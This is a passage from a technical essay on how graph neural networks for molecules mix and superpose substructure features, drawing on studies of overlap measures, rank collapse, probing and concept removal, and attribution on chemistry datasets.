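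ReLU has a similar effect. The unit ReLU(c + o − 3) gives 1 for the branched carbon of propan-2-ol, which has three neighbours. Removing any one of them lowers the output to 0, so each neighbour seems to account for the whole 1, and the three contributions add up to 3. Assigning a third to each would be a convention, since the formula doesn't specify how to divide the output. This joint effect also lets the unit distinguish the two propanols.

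Mixing depends on whether the nonlinear step comes before or after the sum. The ReLU in the library version of GINE acts on one neighbour and its bond at a time, so its output can still be attributed to that neighbour. The MLP that follows the sum acts on all the neighbours together. Xiao and colleagues avoid this mixing in one part of their model by computing a separate term for each neighbouring cell and then only adding these terms together. That part predicted gene activity nearly as well as a multi-layer part without the restriction, with an average correlation of 0.190 compared with 0.193.

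The walk expansion partly holds for networks with nonlinear layers. *Higher-Order Explanations of Graph Neural Networks via Relevant Walks* (Schnake, Eberle and colleagues, 2020) proves that a network's output is still an exact sum of terms, each belonging to a walk, if every function in the network is piecewise linear and doubles its output when its input doubles, as ReLU layers without biases do. However, the size of each term depends on which ReLUs are active, and therefore on the rest of the graph, so the same walk can contribute a lot to the output for one molecule and nothing for another. With biases, the terms of this basic expansion no longer add up to the output.

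### The readout discards location

2-Methylpentane and 3-methylpentane are both five-carbon chains with a methyl branch, on the second carbon in the first molecule and the third in the other. If every carbon starts with the value 1, two linear message-passing layers give the branching carbon a value of 11 in 2-methylpentane and 12 in 3-methylpentane. The atoms' vectors therefore differ between the molecules, but the sum over all atoms is 46 for both.

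After a sum or mean readout, a linear predictor's output is an exact sum of one term per atom, up to a constant. For a sum readout and weights w, this follows from w · Σh(v) = Σ w · h(v). But each term describes the atom's surroundings as well as the atom, and a nonlinear predictor, such as the MLP in the GINE of Meggio and colleagues, doesn't preserve this per-atom split. A maximum readout mixes locations differently, because each coordinate takes its largest value across all atoms, so one graph vector can combine entries from many atoms.

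### Too few dimensions for separate coordinates

A dataset with 11 atom types has 11⁵ = 161,051 conceivable label sequences for five atoms in a row. Counting each sequence and its reverse as the same path leaves 81,191. If four of the types are halogens, which normally form one bond and so appear only at the ends of a path, 21,021 remain. Other chemical constraints eliminate most of these, and any one dataset contains fewer still. But a GINE embedding typically has 64 or 128 dimensions, so even a thousand sequences could not each have their own coordinate.

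A narrow vector can still distinguish many graphs, even when it has too few coordinates to give each substructure its own. In *On dimensionality of feature vectors in MPNNs*, Bravo, Kozachinskiy and Rojas (2024) prove that one number per node is enough to match the 1-WL test if the activation function is suitable, such as the sigmoid. Their construction starts by encoding labels as √2, √3, √5 and so on, so that the total determines how many times each label occurs. The digit codes described earlier work the same way, but only for counts up to a fixed limit. In experiments on two collections of 300 random graphs, nearly every random setting of the network's single parameter worked, as long as the arithmetic was precise enough. The proof doesn't cover ReLU, and such a vector would be about as hard to read as the digit codes.

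The GIN equations allow training to give a few important substructures their own coordinates. Pertl and colleagues argue that fixed width creates pressure to share coordinates, but they also found overlapping directions in networks with more dimensions than concepts.

### Why rare features can share dimensions cheaply

Superposition is the sharing of directions by several features, usually because a model represents more features than it has dimensions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied it in a small network that compresses a list of features x into a shorter vector and then tries to rebuild the list:

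h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

Column i of W, written Wᵢ, is the direction that represents feature i. With five features and two dimensions, the learned directions depended on how often the features were present. When all five were always present, the network represented the two most important features in perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four features in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five in directions that formed a pentagon.

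Two forces explain the change. For a version without the ReLU, the error is roughly

Σ Iᵢ(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σ Iⱼ(Wⱼ · Wᵢ)², where the second sum runs over pairs of different features.

Iᵢ is the importance of feature i. The first sum shrinks as the network represents more features, and the second grows as their directions overlap. Without a ReLU, storing more features than dimensions gives no net benefit. With a ReLU, a negative overlap adds no error when only one feature is present, because the ReLU sets the false reading to zero. A negative bias can also remove the false readings caused by small positive overlaps.

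For example, in an idealised pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72° apart and have a cosine of 0.31, while all other pairs have a cosine of −0.81. Suppose a present feature has the value 1, the bias exactly cancels the overlap between neighbours, and the directions are long enough that a feature present alone is read out as 1.

| Features present | Readings for features 1 to 5 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
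| 1 and 2 | 1.45, 1.45, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0, 0.45, 0, 0, 0 |

The network recovers a single feature perfectly, but when features 1 and 3 occur together, it produces a reading for feature 2, which is absent, and none for features 1 and 3. If the features occur independently and each is present in 10% of inputs, two or more occur together in about 8% of inputs. If each is present in 1%, this falls to about 0.1%, so the network makes this kind of mistake very rarely and can represent three extra features. Sharing is even easier in higher dimensions, because the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. The matrix WᵀW contains all the overlaps, and *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) describes how its off-diagonal entries grow from minimal to substantial as the network packs more features into each dimension.

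Molecules fit these assumptions only in part. Rare groups that seldom occur together are good candidates for sharing embedding dimensions with little interference. Nested substructures are poor candidates because a molecule that contains a longer path always contains the shorter paths within it. Some substructures, such as carbon–carbon bonds, are also common. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how far their toy results generalise to real networks.

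### Rotating the embedding

Even with enough dimensions, the features don't have to line up with the coordinates. If a linear predictor computes w · z from a graph embedding z, applying the same rotation to z and w leaves the prediction unchanged. For example, a 45° rotation turns (21,5) and (22,6) into about (11.3, 18.4) and (11.3, 19.8). A predictor that read only the oxygen entry, with weights (0,1), now has weights of about (−0.71, 0.71) and still gives 5 and 6, but neither entry of the new vectors is the oxygen total. Elhage and colleagues show that the same holds for any invertible matrix M, as long as the next layer's weights include its inverse. They say such a representation has no privileged basis, meaning its axes are no more special than any other directions.

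The vectors passed between the layers of a GIN can also be rotated without changing the network's output, provided the weights are adjusted to match. Each MLP ends with a matrix multiplication and a bias, which can absorb the rotation. Summing the rotated vectors of a node's neighbours gives the same result as rotating their sum, so the first matrix of the next MLP can undo the rotation. Sum and mean readouts preserve the rotation in the same way.

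ReLU breaks this rotational freedom because it acts on each coordinate separately. It turns (1,−1) into (1,0), but after a 45° rotation the same vector is (1.41,0), which ReLU leaves unchanged. This fixes the axes for the hidden units inside each MLP, for the layers of GINE that end in a ReLU, and for the library version, which applies a ReLU to each neighbour's vector. A maximum readout also breaks the freedom. According to Pertl and colleagues, it pulls features towards the axes during training too, because the largest entries receive the largest updates. Special axes make features more likely to line up with coordinates, but superposition can still spread several features across the same coordinates.

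### Over-smoothing and over-squashing are different problems

In over-smoothing, a graph's node embeddings become more alike as the network gets deeper. Entanglement concerns the contents of a single embedding, and it appears in the propanols after two layers, while the atoms' vectors are still clearly different. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Errica (2025), in *Oversmoothing, "Oversquashing", Heterophily, Long-Range, and more*, also show that over-smoothing isn't universal. They measured the Dirichlet energy, the sum of squared distances between neighbouring nodes' vectors, in networks of increasing depth on a citation graph. In GIN, this energy grew with depth instead of collapsing.

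Propan-1-ol behaves the same way in the linear example. Its energy rises from 2 to 4 after one layer and 16 after two. But the energy divided by the total squared length of the vectors falls from 0.5 to 0.2 and then to 0.125, so the conclusion depends on the measure. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Errica found similar disagreements between the two measures in other architectures.

They recommend separating two meanings of over-squashing. The first is a computational bottleneck, which arises when too many messages arrive at one node. In one of their examples, three rounds of message passing give a node a tree of 24 entries, although it can reach only nine nodes. The second is a topological bottleneck, which is a property of the graph itself, such as a narrow connection between two large parts.

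Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *gLSTM*, instead distinguish two kinds of over-squashing, one where a distant node has almost no effect on the embedding and one where the embedding has no room to store more information. To test storage alone, they built a task in which a central node receives a key and a value from each neighbour. One layer later, the node receives a query with one of the keys and has to return the matching value. The task needs only two layers, so long distances can't explain a failure.

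Limited storage is the closest of these problems to entanglement, since both can result from compressing many signals into a fixed-size vector. But over-squashing prevents the network from accessing the information, while an entangled embedding may contain everything the predictor needs.

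## How much do substructures overlap in trained networks?

Pertl and colleagues trained small networks on artificial graphs, found a direction in the embedding for each of several known concepts, and compared the directions to measure how much overlap remains after training. In *Global Concept-Based Interpretability for Graph Neural Networks via Neuron Analysis*, Xuanyuan, Barbiero and colleagues had earlier looked for concepts in single neurons, each of which is one coordinate of the embedding. Directions are more general because concepts need not line up with coordinates.

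### Finding a direction for each concept

Pertl and colleagues find directions in two ways. The first is to take the centroid of a class, which is the average embedding of the graphs for which that class is the only correct answer. The second is to train a linear probe, a logistic regression on frozen embeddings that predicts a yes-or-no property, such as whether a node lies in a triangle. The probe computes w · z + b from an embedding z, and the concept's direction is w scaled to length 1, also called the probe normal.

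Both methods use graphs held out from training and drop concepts the network failed to learn. A class counts as active if the network recognises at least half of its graphs and confuses fewer than half with any other class. A probe counts as active if its AUROC is at least 0.60. AUROC is the probability that the probe scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.

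### Four measures

The effective rank estimates how many dimensions a set of k directions really uses. The directions form the rows of a matrix, whose singular values σᵢ measure how far the rows extend along perpendicular axes. With pᵢ = σᵢ / Σσ,

EffRank = exp( −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ ).

If all the non-zero singular values are equal, the effective rank is the number of non-zero singular values. The superposition index is k divided by the effective rank, or the number of features per dimension used.

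The Welch-normalised overlap concerns angles. It takes the average squared cosine over all pairs of directions and compares it with two reference values in r dimensions, where r is the effective rank rounded up. Random directions average 1/r, and the lowest possible average is m = (k − r)/(r(k − 1)), or 0 if k is at most r. Then

WNO = 1 − (1/r − average cos²) / (1/r − m).

A value of 0 means the least possible overlap, 1 means as much overlap as random directions have, and anything above 1 means more.

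The alignment index is the average of the largest absolute entry in each unit-length direction. It equals 1 when every direction lies on a coordinate axis. The table shows all four measures for three features.

| Directions of the three features | Effective rank | Superposition index | Welch-normalised overlap | Alignment index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on three perpendicular axes | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
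| in a plane, 120° apart, one on an axis | 2 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.91 |
| two on one axis, the third on another | 1.97 | 1.52 | 0.33 | 1 |
| in a plane, at 0°, 10° and 20° to an axis | 1.46 | 2.06 | 2.76 | 0.97 |

Pertl and colleagues add the overlap measure because the superposition index barely distinguishes three evenly spread directions from an arrangement in which two features coincide. High alignment doesn't imply separation either, since the alignment index is 1 even when two features share an axis completely. The minimum alignment index in d dimensions is 1/√d, which occurs only when all entries have equal magnitude. Pertl and colleagues give this as the typical value for random directions, but in 16 dimensions random directions average about 0.5, while the minimum is 0.25.

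### Chains: what width does

The PAIRWISE dataset consists of chains of 20 nodes. Each node has a 10% chance of being blank and otherwise has one of 16 types, chosen at random. Class c is correct if two neighbouring nodes both have type c, so a chain can have several correct classes or none. Because all the graphs have the same shape, any overlap comes from the node types.

Pertl and colleagues trained GCN, GIN and GAT networks on 2,000 chains. Each network had two message-passing layers and a mean readout. The first layer had 16 channels, and they varied the width d of the second. They used the class centroids for graph embeddings and trained probes for node embeddings on two kinds of concept: "this node has type t" and "a neighbour of this node has type t".

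As the width d grew, overlap fell, rose around d = 16, where the width matches the number of classes, and fell from there on. In wide networks the class centroids were close to ideally spaced, with a superposition index near 1 and a Welch-normalised overlap near 0. The node-level directions often had an overlap near 1, no better than random. Pertl and colleagues infer that the readout largely separates what is still mixed in the last node layer.

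They explain the bump by arguing that a wider layer makes it easier both to form new feature directions and to spread out existing ones. Around d = 16, the network uses the extra room to form new directions, which crowd the old ones. Once it has formed them all, further width spreads them apart. Consistent with this, the peak tends to occur where the number of active features stops growing. But the measures cover only active features, so wider networks may score worse around the peak because newly learned, poorly defined features enter the comparison. Following one fixed set of features across all widths would separate the two explanations.

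Having more features than dimensions forces only mild overlap. Under the classical Welch bound, given in the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), at least one pair among k unit-length directions in d dimensions must have an absolute cosine of √((k − d)/(d(k − 1))) or more. For 16 features in 10 dimensions, this minimum is 0.2.

### Rings: overlap with room to spare

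Much stronger overlap appeared in the CONJUNCTION dataset, where nothing forces it. Each graph contains rings of three, four, five or six nodes, with up to nine rings of each size. Label A applies if the graph has both a triangle and a hexagon, and label B if it has both a square and a pentagon. The rings share no nodes, and each has one junction node where short bridges to other rings and sometimes short tails attach. The only input for each node is its degree, its number of neighbours.

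Pertl and colleagues trained networks with three layers of 16 channels from 250 random starting points per architecture. For each ring size, they fitted a node-level probe for whether a node is in a ring of that size and a graph-level probe for whether a graph contains one. The table gives the share of runs in which at least one pair of ring sizes had an absolute cosine above 0.9.

| Network | Nodes, mean readout | Nodes, max readout | Graphs, mean readout | Graphs, max readout |
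|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 87.8% | 78.8% | 44.9% | 20.2% |
| GAT | 64.1% | 63.0% | 10.0% | 12.2% |
| GIN | 44.4% | 41.2% | 1.1% | 9.2% |

Two random directions in 16 dimensions would have a cosine similarity above 0.9 about once in a million pairs. The overlapping pairs were usually triangles with squares or pentagons with hexagons. All four node-level directions nearly coincided in 15.1% of the GCN runs with a mean readout and in about 1% of GIN runs. Pertl and colleagues interpret this as a general signal of "cycleness".

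Two directions with a cosine of 0.9 are still 26° apart, and the component of one perpendicular to the other has 44% of its length. A later layer can use that component if there is little noise, and many networks with perfect test accuracy had overlapping node-level directions.

The readout rearranges the directions according to the labels. In GIN with a mean readout, the graph-level triangle direction lined up with the hexagon direction, and both belong to label A. The data may contribute to this, since the presence of triangles and that of hexagons have a correlation of 0.47 across the dataset by construction. But squares and pentagons are equally correlated, and their directions opposed each other.

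Pertl and colleagues rank the architectures by how much they mix substructures. GCN's normalised sum smooths the signals of neighbouring nodes, so different rings share a few directions. GAT's learned weights make the mixing more selective. GIN's MLP can rotate and switch channels after the sum, which allows more specialised directions.

They also conclude that a maximum readout reduces sharing. They argue that a single channel can't record a conjunction under a maximum, because a large triangle signal would hide a smaller hexagon signal, so the two have to use different channels. The figures support this clearly only for GCN. The node-level drops of 3.2 points for GIN and 1.1 points for GAT could have arisen by chance in about 250 runs, and at the graph level GIN's share rose from 1.1% to 9.2%.

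### Why sharper pooling favours the axes

To study pooling between the mean and the maximum, Pertl and colleagues use a power mean. For non-negative entries x₁ to x_N of one channel across N nodes, it is

( (x₁ᵖ + … + x_Nᵖ) / N )^(1/p).

This is the ordinary mean when p = 1 and approaches the maximum as p grows. In networks with 10 or 22 channels, trained on PAIRWISE from 16 random starting points, graph-level alignment with the axes generally increased once p exceeded 1. In the narrow networks, alignment sometimes dipped above p = 2, where training became less stable.

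One explanation is that, within a channel, the gradient for a node's entry x is proportional to xᵖ⁻¹. At p = 1 all nodes receive the same gradient, but at p = 4 a node with an entry of 2 receives eight times the gradient of a node with an entry of 1, so large entries have more influence on the next update. This favours features concentrated in a few coordinates.

Noise also favors axis-aligned vectors under maximum pooling. Suppose a feature has length 1 in a 16-dimensional embedding. On an axis, it has one entry of 1, while in a typical oblique direction its entries are around 0.25. If 20 other nodes contribute random values with a standard deviation of 0.2, the largest in each coordinate is usually about 0.4. Maximum pooling then keeps the entry of 1 but replaces the entries of 0.25 with noise. Pertl and colleagues found this advantage in a simulation with 2 to 20 dimensions.

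The effect of the power mean also depends on where it is applied. In the readout, it acts after the nodes have mixed their signals, so its effect is clearest in the graph embedding. In the last message-passing layer, it increased alignment for both nodes and graphs and reliably lowered the number of features per dimension at the node level. The graph-level superposition index hardly changed, because it was already close to 1 in the wide networks, and in the narrow ones better alignment could not make up for having too few dimensions.

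### Rank collapse

Some trained networks leave much of their width unused. Pertl and colleagues stack all the graph embeddings in a matrix and count the singular values that are at least one ten-thousandth of the largest. They call a run collapsed if this count, the numerical rank, is below the number of active features, which forces the features to share dimensions. On PAIRWISE, some runs grew to the full rank of 16 during training. In others it stayed lower, sometimes far below the number of features, although accuracy could remain high. The smallest singular values in these runs rose briefly and then fell back.

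One cause is the final ReLU. If a channel's input to the ReLU is negative for every graph, its output is always zero, and the embeddings lose a dimension. The channel also receives no gradient, so it can't recover without changes elsewhere in the network. Leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a small number instead of setting them to zero, substantially reduced the number of dead channels in GIN networks with a final layer of six channels.

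The loss function can also keep class directions confined to fewer dimensions. Binary cross-entropy is lower when a network gives each class a high score on its own graphs and a low score on other graphs, which favours class directions more than 90° apart. Three directions in a plane can be 120° apart, with cosines of −0.5. Tilting one of them 30° out of the plane changes its cosines with the other two to −0.43. This makes the classes less opposed, so the loss rises slightly and training pushes the direction back into the plane. The direction leaves the plane only when the new dimension improves predictions enough to outweigh this rise in loss. This argument considers tilting only one direction at a time, and the network might leave the plane more easily if several moved together.

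In r dimensions, at most r + 1 directions can all be more than 90° apart, and at most 2r can all be at least 90° apart. A low-rank arrangement should therefore become harder to maintain as features are added. Pertl and colleagues nevertheless report more collapse with more features, with narrower layers, and in GIN than in GCN. Their definition may explain part of this, because a network with fewer channels than active features counts as collapsed even if it uses every channel.

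Rank can also fall among the nodes of a single graph. *Towards Understanding and Avoiding Limitations of Convolutions on Graphs* (2026) proves that, under mild assumptions, repeated message passing typically drives the matrix of node vectors towards rank one. In the linear example, the effective rank of the vectors for propan-1-ol's four heavy atoms falls from 1.93 to 1.69 after one layer and 1.51 after two. *Are We Measuring Oversmoothing in Graph Neural Networks Correctly?* (2025) recommends rank as a measure of over-smoothing partly because it doesn't depend on vector length, which made the energy measures disagree for propan-1-ol.

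Some loss of rank may also happen before training. *When Graph-JEPA Learns the Wrong Thing* (2026) reports that message passing reduced the effective rank of the node embeddings from 54.9 to 18.0 in a self-supervised graph network. The effective rank after pooling did not change from its value before the first training step. This network had a different objective from those of Pertl and colleagues, but the result is a reason to use untrained networks as a control for their measurements too.

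Pertl and colleagues recommend making the final layer modestly wider, using leaky ReLU in the final MLP, and pooling as sharply as stable training allows. Leaky ReLU has the clearest support because it removes an identified cause of lost dimensions. A modest increase in width could increase overlap in a network that is still narrower than its number of features, since overlap rose around that point in their experiments. Pure maximum pooling also discards counts. They say these changes improve interpretability without sacrificing accuracy, but they measured geometry and did not test whether the changes helped anyone explain predictions.

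### What the ring probes may be detecting

An AUROC of 0.60 is a low threshold. If the scores of positive and negative nodes are normally distributed with the same spread, their averages need to be only 0.36 standard deviations apart to reach it. In CONJUNCTION, a probe can exceed it without information about ring size. The graphs are generated with an average of about two non-ring nodes per ring, so a probe that identifies ring membership perfectly, but not ring size, would score about 0.67 for triangles and 0.70 for hexagons.

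One layer is enough to tell whether a node lies in a ring. A node does so exactly when it is a junction, with three or more neighbours, or when it has degree two and a neighbour of degree two. A network that encoded only this distinction would have four active features along one direction and a superposition index close to 4. The index would then reflect a failure to distinguish ring sizes rather than four separate concepts stored in shared dimensions. This explanation can't apply to the networks with perfect accuracy, because their predictions depend on ring size.

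Depth is another limit, since three layers are too few to follow a walk all the way around a hexagon. The network could instead use the length of runs of degree-two nodes, because every ring in these graphs is such a run, starting and ending at the same junction. The run has four nodes in a pentagon and five in a hexagon. A supposed hexagon probe may therefore detect long runs of degree-two nodes, and it could respond the same way to an unbranched chain. This fits the finding by Nikolentzos and colleagues that trained node vectors track the walks leaving a node, since the number of these walks depends on how close the nearest junction is.

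The shortcut works for only some nodes. A node next to a pentagon's junction has the junction on one side and three degree-two nodes on the other, and so does a node next to a hexagon's junction. If the surroundings of the junctions match, no three-layer message-passing network can distinguish these two nodes, or distinguish the junctions of squares, pentagons and hexagons from one another. Three layers can identify the ring size for all three nodes of a triangle, three of a square's four, two of a pentagon's five and three of a hexagon's six.

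This ambiguity probably explains only a small part of the overlap. Despite the ambiguity, an ideal classifier would reach an AUROC of about 0.95 for pentagons and 0.96 for hexagons, given the average make-up of the graphs. It also can't explain why triangles and squares overlap, because three layers are enough to separate their nodes. The trained networks must have either failed to encode available information or encoded it in similar directions.

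### Similar probes, different encodings

A probe normal is the direction that best reads a concept out of the embedding, but the embedding may move in a different direction when the concept is present. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) calls the readout direction a filter and the direction of movement a pattern, following a distinction from brain imaging. The two can differ greatly if something else also affects the embedding.

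Suppose triangle membership adds (1, 0, 0) to a node's vector, square membership adds (0, 1, 0), and some nuisance, such as a crowded neighbourhood, adds a varying multiple of (1, 1, 0.1). The triangle and square directions are perpendicular. Probes that read them without interference have to subtract the nuisance, which they can estimate only from the third coordinate. The exact readouts are (1, 0, −10) for triangles and (0, 1, −10) for squares, and their cosine is 0.99. By the criterion of Pertl and colleagues, this pair would count as strongly overlapping.

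The error can also go the other way, with perpendicular probes for nearly parallel encodings. If the two ring sizes add (1, 0, 10) and (0, 1, 10) to the embedding, their encodings have a cosine of 0.99, but the perpendicular probes (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) recover both exactly.

*Navigating Neural Space* (2022) shows the same divergence for logistic probes fitted to simulated two-dimensional data. The concept lies along the horizontal axis, but the probe tilts away from it to reduce the influence of a distracting signal. Rescaling one coordinate is also enough to tilt the probe. A direction estimated from the concept's average effect on the data stays on the axis.

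Neither the angle between two probes nor the angle between two encodings determines how much one feature disturbs the reading of another. Shi and colleagues write the output of a linear readout vᵢ for feature i as

vᵢ · h = (vᵢ · wᵢ)fᵢ + Σ (vᵢ · wⱼ)fⱼ + noise, where the sum runs over the other features j.

Here h is the embedding, fᵢ is the value of feature i and wᵢ is its encoding direction. The interference depends on vᵢ · wⱼ, the overlap between feature i's readout and feature j's encoding. This overlap is zero for the two ring sizes in both three-dimensional examples.

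The class centroids in PAIRWISE are closer to encoding directions, since they average the embeddings themselves. The CONJUNCTION table uses probes at both levels. There is also an indirect reason to doubt that the encodings fully coincide in the accurate networks with a mean readout. A mean adds up the nodes' contributions, so if triangles and squares moved the embedding in exactly the same direction, a few squares could have much the same effect as a larger number of triangles. It would then be hard to determine from the embedding which ring sizes were present. The angles between the encodings could be measured by averaging the same trained networks' embeddings for each ring size.

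Absolute cosines also count opposite directions as overlapping, although a ReLU can often separate them, as in the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues. Shi and colleagues consider two independent features that share one dimension with opposite signs. If each is present in 5% of inputs, a ReLU readout recovers about 95% of the variation in each feature, while the best linear readout recovers half. The ReLU readout fails only when both features are present, and in CONJUNCTION no node lies in two rings.

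### Measurements on real graphs

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have repeated these measurements on molecules or other real graphs. The artificial graphs have at most 16 classes, which are unrelated to one another in PAIRWISE and mutually exclusive at the node level in CONJUNCTION. Molecules have far more substructures, and many contain one another, both of which could increase the overlap. However, atoms carry element labels, which give a network more information than degrees alone.

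The closest molecular evidence comes from *MMGNN* (2026), which compares one pair of compounds that share a large scaffold but differ in a few small groups. Only one crosses the blood–brain barrier. In an ordinary message-passing network, the two molecules' final-layer vectors, averaged by element, were poorly separated, and the network wrongly predicted that both would cross. This fits the idea that a large shared structure can mask the effect of a small group. But the comparison measures the similarity of two whole molecules, chosen as an illustration, and provides little evidence about the groups' directions in the embedding space.

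Results from a chemistry language model, rather than a graph neural network, suggest that rare functional groups seldom have a dedicated coordinate. *Unveiling Latent Knowledge in Chemistry Language Models through Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) looks for the single neuron that best detects each functional group. It scores them by F1, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of cases found and is 1 for a perfect detector. The best neuron scored 0.938 for alkyl carbon (present in 88% of molecules), 0.654 for hydroxyl (40%), and 0.056 for nitrate (0.1%). A rotation alone could produce such low scores, so they don't establish overlap. A learned combination of neurons detected nitrate with an F1 of 1.000, so the model did contain a usable signal for it.

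That combination came from a sparse autoencoder, a model trained to rebuild each embedding from a few features in a much larger learned set. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* uses sparse autoencoders to measure superposition without a predefined list of concepts. This would suit molecules better than a probe for every conceivable substructure. *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025) trained a sparse autoencoder on the node embeddings of GraphCast, a weather-forecasting model built around a graph neural network, and found interpretable physical features.

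## What can no longer be read off when substructures overlap?

The group-count model for boiling points lets a user do four things that a dense embedding makes difficult:

- **List the features.** The table has one row for each.
- **Give each a contribution.** The hydroxyl group adds 92.88 K to the estimate for propan-1-ol.
- **Check for a feature the model should not use.** Any such feature would have its own row and weight.
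- **Remove one feature.** Setting its weight to zero leaves every other contribution unchanged.

This is possible even if a model isn't strictly proportional. Meggio and colleagues start from a model with a separate coefficient for each labelled path and each number of times it occurs. The prediction is the sum of the coefficients that match each path's count, so two copies of a path need not contribute twice as much as one.

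A GINE with a 64-entry embedding produces 64 unnamed numbers, not a list of substructures. A user can build the list by finding a direction for each substructure they think to look for, but it will omit any others. How well the other three operations work depends on how much those directions overlap.

### Two directions with a cosine of 0.9

Suppose a nitro group moves a graph's embedding by one unit in direction a, a carboxyl group moves it by one unit in direction b, and the cosine between a and b is 0.9. Some overlap would be unsurprising because both groups have an atom bonded to two oxygens. Pertl and colleagues often found this level of overlap between ring probes, although probe directions can differ from encoding directions.

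If a molecule has n nitro groups and c carboxyl groups, and nothing else affects the embedding, then z = n·a + c·b. The simplest way to look for nitro groups is to project z onto a.

| Groups in the molecule | Projection onto a (nitro) | Projection onto b (carboxyl) |
|---|---|---|
| one nitro | 1 | 0.9 |
| one carboxyl | 0.9 | 1 |
| one of each | 1.9 | 1.9 |

A molecule with only a carboxyl group gets a nitro reading of 0.9. Anyone who used this reading to calculate the nitro group's contribution would attribute 90% of its usual effect to a molecule that has no nitro group.

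The two projections together solve the problem. Since a·z = n + 0.9c and b·z = 0.9n + c,

n = (a·z − 0.9 b·z) / (1 − 0.9²).

For the molecule with only a carboxyl group, this gives (0.9 − 0.9)/0.19 = 0, which is correct. Without noise, two known directions can always be separated exactly if they are not parallel. Overlap alone therefore destroys no information, so any loss of interpretability must have another cause.

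One source of error is the rest of the molecule, which also moves the embedding. A trained network is deterministic, but this movement looks like noise to someone estimating n and c. If the noise is equally strong in every direction, estimating n and c jointly at a cosine of 0.9 multiplies the variance by 1/(1 − 0.9²), or about 5.3, compared with perpendicular directions. The factor is about 1.3 at a cosine of 0.5 and 50 at 0.99. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2 and the user reports a nitro group whenever the estimate exceeds 0.5, the user would miss a single nitro group about 0.6% of the time with perpendicular directions and about 14% of the time at a cosine of 0.9.

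Errors also arise when the user knows the directions imperfectly. If the user's estimate of b is tilted 5° away from a, each carboxyl group adds a false 0.17 to the nitro estimate. A substructure missing from the user's list can cause a larger error, up to 2.3 per unit if it points in the worst direction.

Exact separation also becomes impossible when there are more features than dimensions. Suppose three features have unit directions in a plane, at 0°, 60° and 120°. The directions at 0° and 120° add up to the one at 60°, so a molecule with both outer features gets the same vector as a molecule with only the middle one. The user then needs outside knowledge to choose between the two explanations, for example that the outer features almost never occur together.

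### Removing one feature changes the others

To remove nitro groups from the embedding, a user could project out the nitro direction a, replacing z with z − (a·z)a. This also turns the carboxyl direction b into b − 0.9a, which reduces its squared length by 81%, to 0.19.

The projection's effect on predictions depends on the predictor. Suppose a linear predictor adds 1 to a toxicity score for each nitro group and nothing for a carboxyl group. After the projection, nitro groups have no effect, but each carboxyl group lowers the score by 0.9. If each group originally added 1, the carboxyl group's effect falls to 0.1. In the group-count model, deleting the nitro row would have left the carboxyl weight unchanged in both cases.

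A user who knows both directions can avoid this by estimating n and c jointly and subtracting only n·a, which leaves c·b intact. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) develops a general version of this idea, called SPLICE. It stops any linear classifier from predicting an unwanted concept while exactly preserving the embedding's covariance with a chosen label. SPLICE requires the concept and the label to covary with different directions in the embedding, and it guarantees protection only for that label.

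The more careful projection doesn't recover information. Holstege and colleagues prove that all projections that remove the same directions lead to the same predictions once an unregularised linear predictor is retrained. In the nitro example, the simple projection shrinks the carboxyl signal to 0.44 of its length, while the careful one preserves the signal's length but multiplies the noise by 2.3, so both give the same signal-to-noise ratio. The choice matters when the predictor stays fixed, as it must when the aim is to explain an existing model.

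Removal can also fail when the encodings are perpendicular, because the user usually has to estimate the direction with a probe. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a probe can rely on correlated features even when the concept's own features are enough for perfect accuracy. For example, suppose nitro and carboxyl groups have separate coordinates but often occur together, and the nitro probe tilts to (0.9, 0.44). Projecting out this direction leaves 19% of the nitro group's squared length and removes 19% of the carboxyl group's. Each nitro group now also shifts the carboxyl coordinate by −0.39, so a predictor that reads only that coordinate starts to respond to nitro groups.

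Kumar and colleagues confirmed the problem on four text datasets. As the correlation between the concept and the task increased, repeated projection removed more of the features needed for the task, until the classifier did no better than chance. This also undermines the common practice of treating a drop in accuracy after removing a concept as evidence that the model used it. Both papers tested removal mainly on language models. For graph embeddings, the claim that removing one feature damages others is still an inference from the geometry.

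### Perfect test scores from the wrong substructure

If a linear predictor has weights w and the embedding represents nitro groups along a direction a, we can check whether the predictor uses nitro groups by computing w · a. It ignores them only if w · a = 0. Without a reliable direction, users often rely on test accuracy instead, which can be misleading.

In *Using attribution to decode binding mechanism in neural network models for chemistry*, McCloskey, Taly and colleagues (2019) tested this with artificial rules for whether a molecule binds to a protein. They made 16 rules from ten functional groups, with up to four groups per rule, such as "naphthalene and no primary amine", and labelled real molecules from the ZINC database by each rule. To reduce bias, they included 1,200 molecules for every combination of present and absent groups. They set aside about a tenth for testing.

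They trained two kinds of graph network on each rule, a graph convolution network and a message-passing network, both of which took features of atoms and atom pairs as input. They then used an attribution method called integrated gradients to score how much each atom contributed to a prediction. Their measure, the attribution AUC, is roughly the probability that an atom belonging to the rule's groups scores higher than another atom in the same molecule. For groups that must be absent, they reverse the scores. The 2018 preprint of the study, *Using Attribution to Decode Dataset Bias in Neural Network Models for Chemistry*, lists the results for all the rules, including these five:

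| Rule for binding | Graph convolution: test AUROC | Graph convolution: attribution AUC | Message passing: test AUROC | Message passing: attribution AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| phenyl | 0.995 | 0.98 | 1.0 | 0.99 |
| naphthalene and no primary amine | 0.999 | 0.89 | 1.0 | 0.77 |
| fluoride and carbonyl | 1.0 | 0.77 | 1.0 | 0.61 |
| primary amine and ether and phenyl | 0.995 | 0.70 | 0.99 | 0.60 |
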